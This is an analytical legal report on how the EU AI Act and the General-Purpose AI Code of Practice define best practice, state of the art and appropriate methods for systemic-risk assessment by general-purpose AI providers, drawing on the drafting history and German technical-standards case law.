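# Best practice and state of the art as standards for systemic risk assessment by general-purpose AI providers

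## What EU law requires and why it leaves the methods open

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. All providers of these models (the companies or bodies that develop them and place them on the EU market) must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack.

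The Act mostly does not name the methods for assessing systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out the steps of an assessment in more detail, but it also leaves much of the choice of methods open. Providers that have signed the Code commit to using "appropriate" methods. The Code links "appropriate" to best practice, which is roughly what providers accept as the best methods, and to the state of the art, which is the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. Providers that want to comply and officials who want to check compliance therefore have to find out what people in the field currently do and know.

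### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51, a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also give a model this status by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

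Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

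The computation threshold is outdated. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page carries a July 2025 statement by the experts who drafted that part of the Code. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would bear the extra duties, but they pointed to estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the figure or look for thresholds based on something other than computation. Article 51(3) lets the Commission do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

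### The four duties

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of these models. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, they must:

- (a) evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
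- (c) track and document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- (d) ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

A systemic risk, for this purpose, is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses and users that build on the model.

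Only duty (a) has any wording on how to test, and its terms are in tension, because "standardised" suggests a settled, ready-made protocol while "state of the art" suggests something that keeps changing. Article 55 names no protocol, and duty (b), the broadest of the four, does not mention method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on implementation and thought it unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice.

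### The Code of Practice

The Act addresses that vagueness through a code of practice. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code and allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, the work began in July 2024 under thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part and sent in over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after the first deadline but before the second. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk, and Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that wrote it.

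The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not listed, nor are the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The list does not reliably show which providers have a model with systemic risk, because any provider of a general-purpose model may sign. Providers that do not sign must still meet their legal duties and show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

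Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume it complies with the AI Act. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". CSET was therefore wrong to tell its readers that signatories would enjoy one. The Commission did publish an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) had already stated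 at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories gain a more modest benefit, which is that the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

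Enforcement began promptly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from December 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

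Just before enforcement started, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in force since 27 July 2026. Its delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the omnibus neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models, and the Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 51. The omnibus did remove the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to give a code general validity across the Union by approving it through an implementing act. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office also gained exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

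### How an assessment runs

Under the Code, a signatory first writes a Framework describing how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risk across its models. It then runs a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market, and lighter checks throughout the model's life. In the assessment, the signatory identifies risks, such as that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, then analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable.

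**Identification.** The provider lists the risks that could stem from the model and keeps those that are systemic. Four "specified systemic risks" go on the list whatever else it finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
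- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The biological weapon belongs to the first category, so the provider cannot exclude it. The provider then writes scenarios, including one in which a person with some training in biology asks the model for help at each point where they would otherwise have given up. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be appropriate.

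**Analysis.** The provider collects evidence about the risk. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as the scientific literature, records of past incidents, interviews with experts and the capabilities of rival models. The rest comes largely from model evaluations, which test what the model can do, tends to do or causes. The provider might ask the model a set of expert questions, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Risk modelling then traces the path from a helpful answer to actual harm. This helps the provider interpret the test results, because a model that explains a textbook well may still be no use at the step where most attempts would fail.

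The provider uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and it keeps monitoring after release. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Two providers with the same evidence could submit estimates in very different formats, and the choice of format alone would not breach the Code.

**Acceptance.** The provider compares the result with its risk tiers, which are measurable levels it defines mainly in terms of capability. One tier might begin where the model gives substantial help to novices, and a higher one where it helps trained specialists. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is acceptable, the provider may go ahead. If not, it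 has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

The provider defines these tiers itself. CSET saw some protection in the requirement to define them in advance, since the provider cannot then move them when a release date is near. Still, the Code does not require a biology test for every model or set a score above which a model is too dangerous to release. It lists question sets, red-teaming (testers attacking the model as an adversary would) and uplift studies as example methods, and the provider must justify its choice.

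### Rules and open standards

Legal writers call this kind of provision a standard, as opposed to a rule. This report calls it an open standard to avoid confusion with technical standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions is an open standard. For AI models, a rule would be "put these 200 questions to the model and do not release it if it answers more than half", and an open standard would be "run an appropriate test". The lawmaker decides in advance what is safe enough when it sets a rule, whereas under an open standard the provider decides first and an authority or a court reviews the decision afterwards.

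The AI Act contains both rules and standards. The 10^25 presumption is a rule that a provider can apply with arithmetic, but within a year of the Act's entry into force the Code's drafters were warning that it would soon catch the wrong models. A statutory list of tests would probably have become outdated faster. Developers can train a model on questions they know in advance, and once most models answer nearly all of them, the score no longer separates a dangerous model from a harmless one. Each update to the list would require a formal amendment. Even the Code, which is much easier to amend than a statute, can go up to two years between reviews, and several generations of models can appear in that time.

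Another reason to leave the methods open is that nobody yet knows which are best. Samwald and colleagues wrote that finding them "remains an evolving challenge", and that a provider which reaches equal or better safety by more efficient means deserves recognition for advancing the field. A fixed test would give providers no reason to look for such means. Providers still cannot choose any method they like, because the same drafters expected that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

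This flexibility leaves providers uncertain, because they have to choose a method before they know whether the AI Office will accept it. Even the simpler parts of the Code need interpreting. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out and almost three months after fines became possible, the European Commission published a report on the meaning of a single commitment, which covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. Questions about how to test a model for biological risk are much harder than the questions about organisation charts and budgets that this commitment raises.

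Another drawback for the public is dependence on whoever knows the technology. To judge whether a test was appropriate, officials need to know what better tests existed, and the companies they supervise hold much of that knowledge. The Code's drafters said in July 2025 that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. But in an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three civil society organisations, with members of the European Parliament and researchers, objected that the most demanding obligations still rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. More staff would help with that but would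 not remove the dependence entirely, because the Code defines best practice by what the providers themselves accept.

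## Reading the terms and finding which one governs each step

The Code uses different words for different steps of an assessment, so a provider that wants to know how good a method has to be must first find the word for that step. Some steps have to be "appropriate", while others need methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". In the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter, Samwald and colleagues define both terms and a third, "best practice", which links them:

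- "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The provider may get there by best practice, by the state of the art or by something more innovative.
- "Best practice" means what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the methods that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time".
- "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

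### What makes a method appropriate

The words "suitable and necessary" come from the three-part proportionality test in EU law. The drafting principles in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included all three parts, requiring a measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary for it, and not excessively burdensome. The final glossary keeps only suitability and necessity. Under this definition, a provider therefore cannot avoid a test just because it is expensive, but can still object that it is unnecessary, for example because a cheaper test would settle the question equally well.

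Suitability depends on what the step is for. Under the Code, the purpose of risk analysis is to help the provider decide whether a risk is acceptable, so a method is suitable if its results can support that decision. A biology question set that every recent model answers almost perfectly cannot support it, even if many providers still use the set.

The rest of the definition lists the permitted routes without ranking them, and nothing below best practice is on the list. The list looks closed, because the glossary uses "including" only for open-ended lists and this definition does not use it. Under the glossary alone, a method that falls short of best practice is never appropriate, but one of the Code's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain its aims) makes this less strict.

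### Whose acceptance makes a best practice

Best practice depends on the views of the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, but its view counts if it has such a model on the EU market. A signatory that offers only small models is not part of this group, so its view does not count. Academic researchers, independent evaluators and the AI Office are also outside the group, although they can influence it.

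If the group stays at the 5 to 15 providers the drafters expected, two or three companies can decide whether a practice counts as accepted. If the computation threshold brings in hundreds, companies that have never run an uplift study will count as much as those that run several a year, because the definition gives no extra weight to experience.

The glossary does not specify how many providers must accept a method, or how they show their acceptance. The phrase "accepted amongst providers" suggests general acceptance. If it meant unanimity, a single company could stop any practice from becoming best practice by refusing to accept it.

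It is clearer that providers have to accept the method as the best one for assessing or mitigating the risk. Widespread use is evidence of that acceptance, but is not enough to establish it. If providers all run a certain test because it is cheap, but admit that a better one exists, the test is common practice and not best practice. Providers could also agree in their publications that long uplift studies give the best evidence on biological risk, yet rarely run them. On a literal reading, uplift studies would still be best practice.

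The answer can also depend on the level of detail, because the definition covers everything from whole "processes" to single "techniques". Providers may accept red-teaming as a method but disagree about how long it should last, who should do it and what access testers need. A provider that points to general acceptance of red-teaming has therefore shown very little about the quality of its own red-teaming.

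### What lies beyond best practice

The definition of the state of the art does not require anyone's agreement, so a method from a university or a public institute can be at the forefront before any provider has adopted it. The definition also includes "governance", which covers organisational arrangements such as who inside a company has the authority to stop a release.

Because the state of the art "goes beyond best practice", a provider cannot show that its evaluation meets that standard by showing that its competitors do the same. Novelty is not enough either, because the Code measures best practice by how well a method assesses and mitigates risk, and a method that goes beyond it presumably has to do this better.

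When providers have already adopted the best method that exists, it is better read as both best practice and state of the art until a better method appears. Read literally, the method would stop being state of the art because it no longer goes beyond best practice, and a provider that must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods would need one that nobody has invented. Recital (i) supports the first reading because it calls for interpreting every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and replacing the best method with a more obscure one would not serve that aim. A provider that relies on this reading should be able to show that it looked for something better.

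The glossary also mentions "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art, which is similarly puzzling because nothing can be ahead of the forefront. The phrase makes sense if the forefront is what is known in the field and a more innovative method is one that a provider has developed but not yet shared. If that is right, a provider does not fall behind the state of the art merely because a competitor keeps a better method secret.

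### When best practice is enough

Under the glossary, best practice can be appropriate. Recital (a) seems to restrict this considerably, because it sets the expectation that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. There are at least three ways to read the two texts together.

On the most permissive reading, providers are free to use best practice wherever the Code asks for something "appropriate", and the recital is only background. The Code's structure is good evidence for this reading, because the drafters would have had no reason to write "at least state-of-the-art" for some steps and "appropriate" for others if both meant the same. Recital (i) also states that any term in the glossary has the meaning given there. A recital cannot override an article in EU legislation, and although the Code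 is not legislation, a lawyer would probably treat its recitals similarly.

A strict reading makes the state of the art the default for every step, with a single exception for risks that a simpler method has conclusively ruled out. This fits the word "unless", which normally introduces the only exception. It also fits recital (i), which calls purposive interpretation "particularly important" because AI develops quickly. The word "often" weakens this reading, because the drafters could have left it out if they had wanted a general rule with one exception.

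The third reading, which seems the best, treats recital (a) as a prediction about the outcome of the glossary's own test, which is whether a method is suitable and necessary. When a model might be dangerous and the evidence is uncertain, an older method will often be too weak to support a decision, so only the state of the art will be suitable. At other times best practice will be good enough, even though nobody has ruled the risk out. This reading gives both texts an effect and explains the word "often". It also means that a provider that defends a method as best practice must explain why it is reliable enough for the decision at hand.

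The safety margin, for example, has to be appropriate. Suppose providers generally accept a certain margin to allow for capabilities that their tests miss, and a new study then finds that tests miss far more than previously thought. On the free-choice reading, a provider may keep the accepted margin until its competitors change theirs. On the strict reading, it has to follow the new research unless it can rule the risk out. On the third reading, it has to follow the research if the finding applies to its own model and could change the decision.

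A provider that thinks a risk is low, or even acceptable, has not "conclusively" ruled it out. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave an example in which a simple test shows that a model's capabilities are, "without reasonable doubt", insufficient for a given level of risk. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions would be such a case, as long as the testers made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. If the model refused half the questions, a poor score would not show that it was unable to answer them.

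It is less clear whether this exception also applies to steps where the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods. In the third draft, the exception was in the measure on model evaluations and made more sophisticated tests unnecessary once a simple but rigorous one had ruled out a level of risk. The final text moved it from that measure to recital (a) and extended it to every kind of method. One could argue that the exception still applies to evaluations because the drafters meant to keep it there, or that it does not because a recital cannot weaken an express commitment.

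Providers can mostly avoid this problem, because a method can be both simple and state of the art. The appendix on similarly safe models requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art" and "light-weight". A short, well-designed question set that still separates strong models from weak ones could therefore meet the requirement. An outdated test would be much harder to justify, even if its result looked conclusive.

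### Proportionality and equally good alternatives

Recital (c) states that the assessment should be proportionate to the systemic risk in its "degree of scrutiny", and especially in the level of detail in documents and reports. A provider can therefore write a shorter report on manipulation than on biological weapons if its model poses far less risk of manipulation. The provider also need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

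The recital affects how much work a provider does more than how good its methods have to be. Nothing in it changes "at least state-of-the-art" to "best practice" for a smaller risk. Proportionality depends on the size of the risk, not on the provider's budget. It can also require more work, since recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are missing or poor. A provider therefore cannot use a lack of evidence about a risk to justify less scrutiny.

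Recital (f) counts more efficient methods with equal or better results as advances in the state of the art. A provider can therefore use such a method even for the steps with the strictest wording, if it can demonstrate those results. For example, a provider could rely on an automated test that predicts the results of uplift studies, but it would have to show that the test works as well as the studies, and it probably could not do that without running at least a few of them for comparison.

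Recitals (a) and (f) both let a provider depart from the most advanced known method, but under recital (a) the provider must show that the risk is absent, while under recital (f) it must show that its own method works at least as well. A provider whose model is clearly capable of causing harm can use only recital (f).

The same recital counts more precise safeguards as progress, such as those that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine. It also notes that these take more technical effort than blunt ones. A provider that claims to have a precise safeguard therefore needs tests of its effects on both dangerous and legitimate uses.

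### The wording of the AI Act

The Code cannot change the Act, and providers that have not signed the Code have to work from the Act alone. Article 55(1)(a)'s "reflecting the state of the art" is looser than the Code's "at least state-of-the-art". A protocol can reflect the state of the art if it incorporates the main lessons of current research, even if a slightly better version has just come out.

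In the Act, the phrase covers only evaluations. The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods in risk modelling and risk estimation, which the Act does not spell out.

Article 8 requires high-risk AI systems to meet their requirements in view of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", whereas Article 55 leaves out "generally acknowledged". Those words imply some agreement among experts, which a new laboratory method does not yet have. One can argue that the legislators left them out of Article 55 on purpose, because they wanted the most capable models to face the newest tests whether or not most experts had endorsed them. One can also argue that "standardised" in Article 55 already implies general acknowledgement, since people rarely standardise a method before they agree on it. Neither argument is decisive, but older EU and national laws with comparable phrases may help to settle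 the question.

"State of the art" means something more advanced in the Code than in Article 8, which covers high-risk systems. Article 8's "generally acknowledged state of the art" resembles what the Code calls best practice, because both depend on acceptance, although the Code counts only acceptance by providers. A lawyer who carried the Article 8 meaning over to the Code would apply too low a standard.

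### How the terms changed between drafts

Across the drafts, the drafters tried several answers to the question of who decides what counts as state of the art. The European Commission announced the first draft on 14 November 2024 in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). According to *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a summary by the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, that draft called for "best-in-class evaluation practices".

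The second draft followed on 19 December 2024. It defined the state of the art separately for different steps:

- A state-of-the-art Framework had to incorporate the best known procedures and take account of other companies' published Frameworks. It did not have to be the most detailed, thorough or conservative one.
- State-of-the-art evaluations were those that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. Benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum did not qualify.
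- State-of-the-art elicitation had to match the best known combination of techniques, including those the provider used internally.
- State-of-the-art safety mitigations had to incorporate the best known procedures, with priority for the most serious risks.

The European Commission's second draft also set numerical minimums for some of these standards. It would have required at least 80% of evaluations for the highest risk tier, and 50% of those for lower tiers, to be state of the art. For the highest tiers, providers would have had to spend at least 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on their largest internal project outside safety. For risk analysis, the draft treated "recognised best practices" as one way to reach the state of the art, whereas the final Code places the state of the art beyond best practice.

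The third draft (March 2025) replaced the separate definitions with a single glossary entry. A method was state of the art if it reflected the forefront by industry consensus, judged objectively and reasonably, or if the AI Office confirmed this in guidance. The AI Office could also list evaluation methods as insufficient. The drafters removed the numerical targets because companies could have met them without improving safety. "Appropriate" and "best practice" did not yet have entries.

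In the final text of July 2025, the drafters split that entry in two. They defined best practice by its acceptance in industry, narrowing "industry" to the providers of models with systemic risk, and defined the state of the art as the forefront. They also added a definition of "appropriate" and put "at least" before "state-of-the-art" in most of the steps that use the term. They removed the AI Office's explicit power to confirm or exclude methods, but under recital (i) signatories must still read the chapter in accordance with any guidance the Office gives on the Act.

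Because of the split, a provider that points to an industry consensus on a method shows only that the method is best practice under the final Code, whereas under the third draft this could have shown that it was state of the art. The second draft would have let the majority opinion of AI safety researchers decide what was state of the art. That opinion no longer has a formal role, but these researchers' publications are still some of the best evidence of where the forefront lies.

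Drafts are weak evidence of what the final text means. The second draft warned that unchanged passages might be ones its drafters had not yet reached. But where the drafters replaced a clear phrase with a different one, as they did with "industry consensus", it is reasonable to assume they wanted a different result.

### Which term governs which step

The table shows what the final Code requires at each step of a risk assessment. "Fixed" means that the requirement does not vary with best practice or the state of the art.

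| Step | Governing term | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | State of the art | "At least" state of the art whenever the provider updates it |
| Model evaluations in a full assessment | At least state of the art | Must also be appropriate for the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art | Must match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model, such as its access to tools |
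| Tests of safety mitigations | At least state of the art | Breadth and depth depend on how far the decision relies on the mitigations |
| Risk modelling | At least state of the art | Must build on the risk scenarios |
| Risk estimation | At least state of the art | Free choice of format, if adequate |
| Benchmarks for similarly safe models | At least state of the art | May be light-weight |
| Risk scenarios | Appropriate | Applies to their number and level of detail |
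| Gathering information that is not specific to the model | Appropriate | Applies to the breadth and depth of the search |
| Risk tiers | Appropriate | Must be measurable and refer to capabilities, with at least one tier not yet reached |
| Safety margin | Appropriate | Must allow for missed capabilities, later improvements and failing safeguards |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate | Must take the Code's list of example methods into account |
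| Time for evaluators | Appropriate | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Scientific rigour of evaluations | Fixed | Valid results within the test and outside it, which others can reproduce |
| Samples in the Model Report | Fixed | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Independent external evaluators | Fixed, with exceptions | Not needed for similarly safe models, or if the provider finds nobody qualified |

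The state of the art mostly governs the methods that produce or interpret evidence, while "appropriate" mostly governs quantity and judgement, such as how many scenarios to write. "Appropriate" is a sensible standard for the number of scenarios, since research rarely gives a best number, but it also applies to the risk tiers, which define how much risk a provider will accept. A provider could therefore test its model with the most advanced methods available and then judge the results against tiers that need only be "appropriate".

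One counter-argument is that the tiers are part of the Framework, which has to be state of the art as a whole, so badly designed tiers would make it fail even if every other part were excellent. But lawyers usually prefer a specific provision to a general one, and the specific provision on tiers uses "appropriate". Both arguments have some force, so a provider would be wise to compare its tiers with the best published ones, whichever argument the AI Office accepts.

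Several terms can apply to a single piece of work. Suppose a provider tests whether its model helps novices to make a biological weapon:

1. It writes an appropriate number of scenarios, for instance one in which a novice needs help with laboratory work and one in which the novice needs help with planning.
2. It chooses an evaluation that is at least state of the art and suits those scenarios.
3. It uses state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at least match what the people in the scenarios could do. If they could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, the testers have to try that too.
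4. It gives the testers enough time, normally 20 business days or more.
5. It includes at least five random samples from the evaluation in its Model Report.

The five samples in this example are a minimum for reporting, so that officials can see what the model wrote, and the AI Office can ask for more. They don't determine how many questions or participants an evaluation needs, which depends on its statistical validity. The 20 business days are the Code's example of an appropriate period, so a provider can allow less time if it has a good reason. Re-running an existing automated test might take only a few days, but designing a new uplift study will often take more than 20.

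The standard of rigour also went through several versions. The third draft expected evaluations to be good enough for a major machine learning conference or a leading scientific journal. The final Code instead requires valid and reproducible results, and it lists ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating the test under different conditions. A provider that ran its evaluations with too few participants would break this requirement even if most other providers did the same.

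The glossary does not define "adequate", a term applied to the format of risk estimates, evaluators' access to the model, and their staff and computing budgets. Some passages give specifics. For example, adequate access for evaluators includes, where appropriate, the model's internal reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Elsewhere, readers have to rely on the ordinary meaning, which is probably close to "suitable".

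### Relief for similar models, interim checks and small firms

The most important relief is for "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider can skip some requirements for a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, with its Model Report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025. The provider must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

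The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards or access to tools, that would materially increase the risk.

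The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk. A model might be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, because its developer has improved its programming skills. If the model is similarly safe for a given risk, the provider does not need independent external evaluators for that risk before release, and it does not have to give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of the Model Report. It still has to identify and analyse the risks itself, although it may reuse earlier work that remains appropriate.

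This route suits cheaper or smaller versions of existing models. A company's new flagship will rarely qualify, since it usually scores higher than its predecessor. However, the cut-off date allows models that were already on the market to serve as reference models, even if they never went through a full assessment under the Code. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters named as examples of models subject to the extra duties in their July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's page.

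In the European Commission's third draft, the provision on reusing earlier analysis covered only models derived directly from the safe reference model, for example by fine-tuning or compression. The drafters warned that a broad definition of similar models could create "a big loop-hole". The final Code drops this restriction and instead guards against abuse by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin when the provider is unsure about the comparison. If a reference model loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it had skipped.

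A separate exception applies to providers that cannot find a qualified external evaluator. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and they must treat the lack of an external evaluation as extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The third draft had given providers until November 2025 to find evaluators because many companies doubted there were enough, but the final text has no grace period.

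The Code also allows "lighter-touch" evaluations between full assessments. The provider runs these at appropriate points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before giving more users access. They can be automated and do not have to meet the standards for elicitation, rigour and external testing that apply to a full assessment. If the results suggest that a risk has grown, the provider has to look more closely or run a full assessment.

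The final Code requires small firms to use state-of-the-art methods, but makes compliance easier in other ways. Recital (h) refers to "simplified ways of compliance" for small and medium enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. These firms may give less detail in their Model Reports, use simpler arrangements for internal responsibility, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations and monitoring. But a start-up with 50 employees and a model at the frontier still has to test it with methods as advanced as those Google uses. Earlier drafts were more lenient. The second encouraged small firms to concentrate on existing evaluations, and the third let those that could not meet the scientific quality standards agree on an alternative with the AI Office.

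## Resolving doubts with older law on technical standards

The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties only since August 2026, and no court appears to have interpreted the Code's definitions yet. Until one does, lawyers have to argue from older law with similar wording. Judges have decided, for example, how advanced a nuclear reactor's safety technology must be and who has to prove that data security was "appropriate". These decisions suggest how a court might reason about the Code, though they do not settle what it means. Judgments of the EU Court of Justice deserve the most weight, because that court reviews the Commission's fines under the AI Act.

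### How lawyers interpret an unclear term

The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 is a useful model of the method. The commitment requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. To work out what this means in practice, the report uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation:

- Literal interpretation looks at the ordinary meaning of the words.
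- Systematic interpretation looks at the surrounding text and at related law.
- Teleological, or purposive, interpretation looks at the aim of the provision.

It also considers the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* ("useful effect"). The latter favours readings that make a provision work in practice.

The same method helps to settle whether evaluations under Article 55 of the AI Act must keep up with methods that most experts have not yet endorsed. Literally, "state of the art" means the most advanced stage of a field, whether or not most experts agree on it. The systematic argument is that Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which Article 8 includes. The purpose of the extra duties is to address new risks that the most capable models may create, which older, widely acknowledged tests can miss. All three arguments favour the more demanding reading.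 Proportionality would still stop the AI Office from insisting on an expensive new test that adds almost nothing.

The EU Court of Justice interprets legislation in much the same way. European Law Blog (2024) described the Court's main judgment on data security, discussed below, as combining literal, systemic and teleological reasoning.

After the legal analysis, the Commission's report compares Commitment 8 with best practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities for providers. AI researchers have also drawn on these industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they have an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Older industries are a good guide to questions of organisation, because an internal auditor does much the same job in a chemical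 company as in an AI company. They are less useful for test methods, since none of them has had to measure whether a chatbot helps novices make a weapon.

The report does not bind a court. It is also unclear whether it counts as AI Office guidance, which signatories must take into account when they read the chapter.

### How advanced a method has to be

German law has a well-developed answer to this question, which goes back to a dispute over a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the reactor, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred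 the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law. The judges reasoned that rigid rules would be a "regression at the expense of safety", while an open term provides "dynamic protection" because the required precautions change with scientific knowledge. The disadvantage is that authorities and courts have to supply the content that parliament left out. How hard this is depends on which of three levels parliament chooses:

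| German level | What an authority has to find out | Closest term in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Best practice |
| State of the art | Which advanced methods work, even without general recognition | State of the art |
| State of science and technology | What current science considers necessary | State of the art, where the forefront is still at the research stage |

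The first level is the easiest to apply, but the judges noted that it lags behind new technology. The second keeps up but makes the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act uses the third, which goes further.

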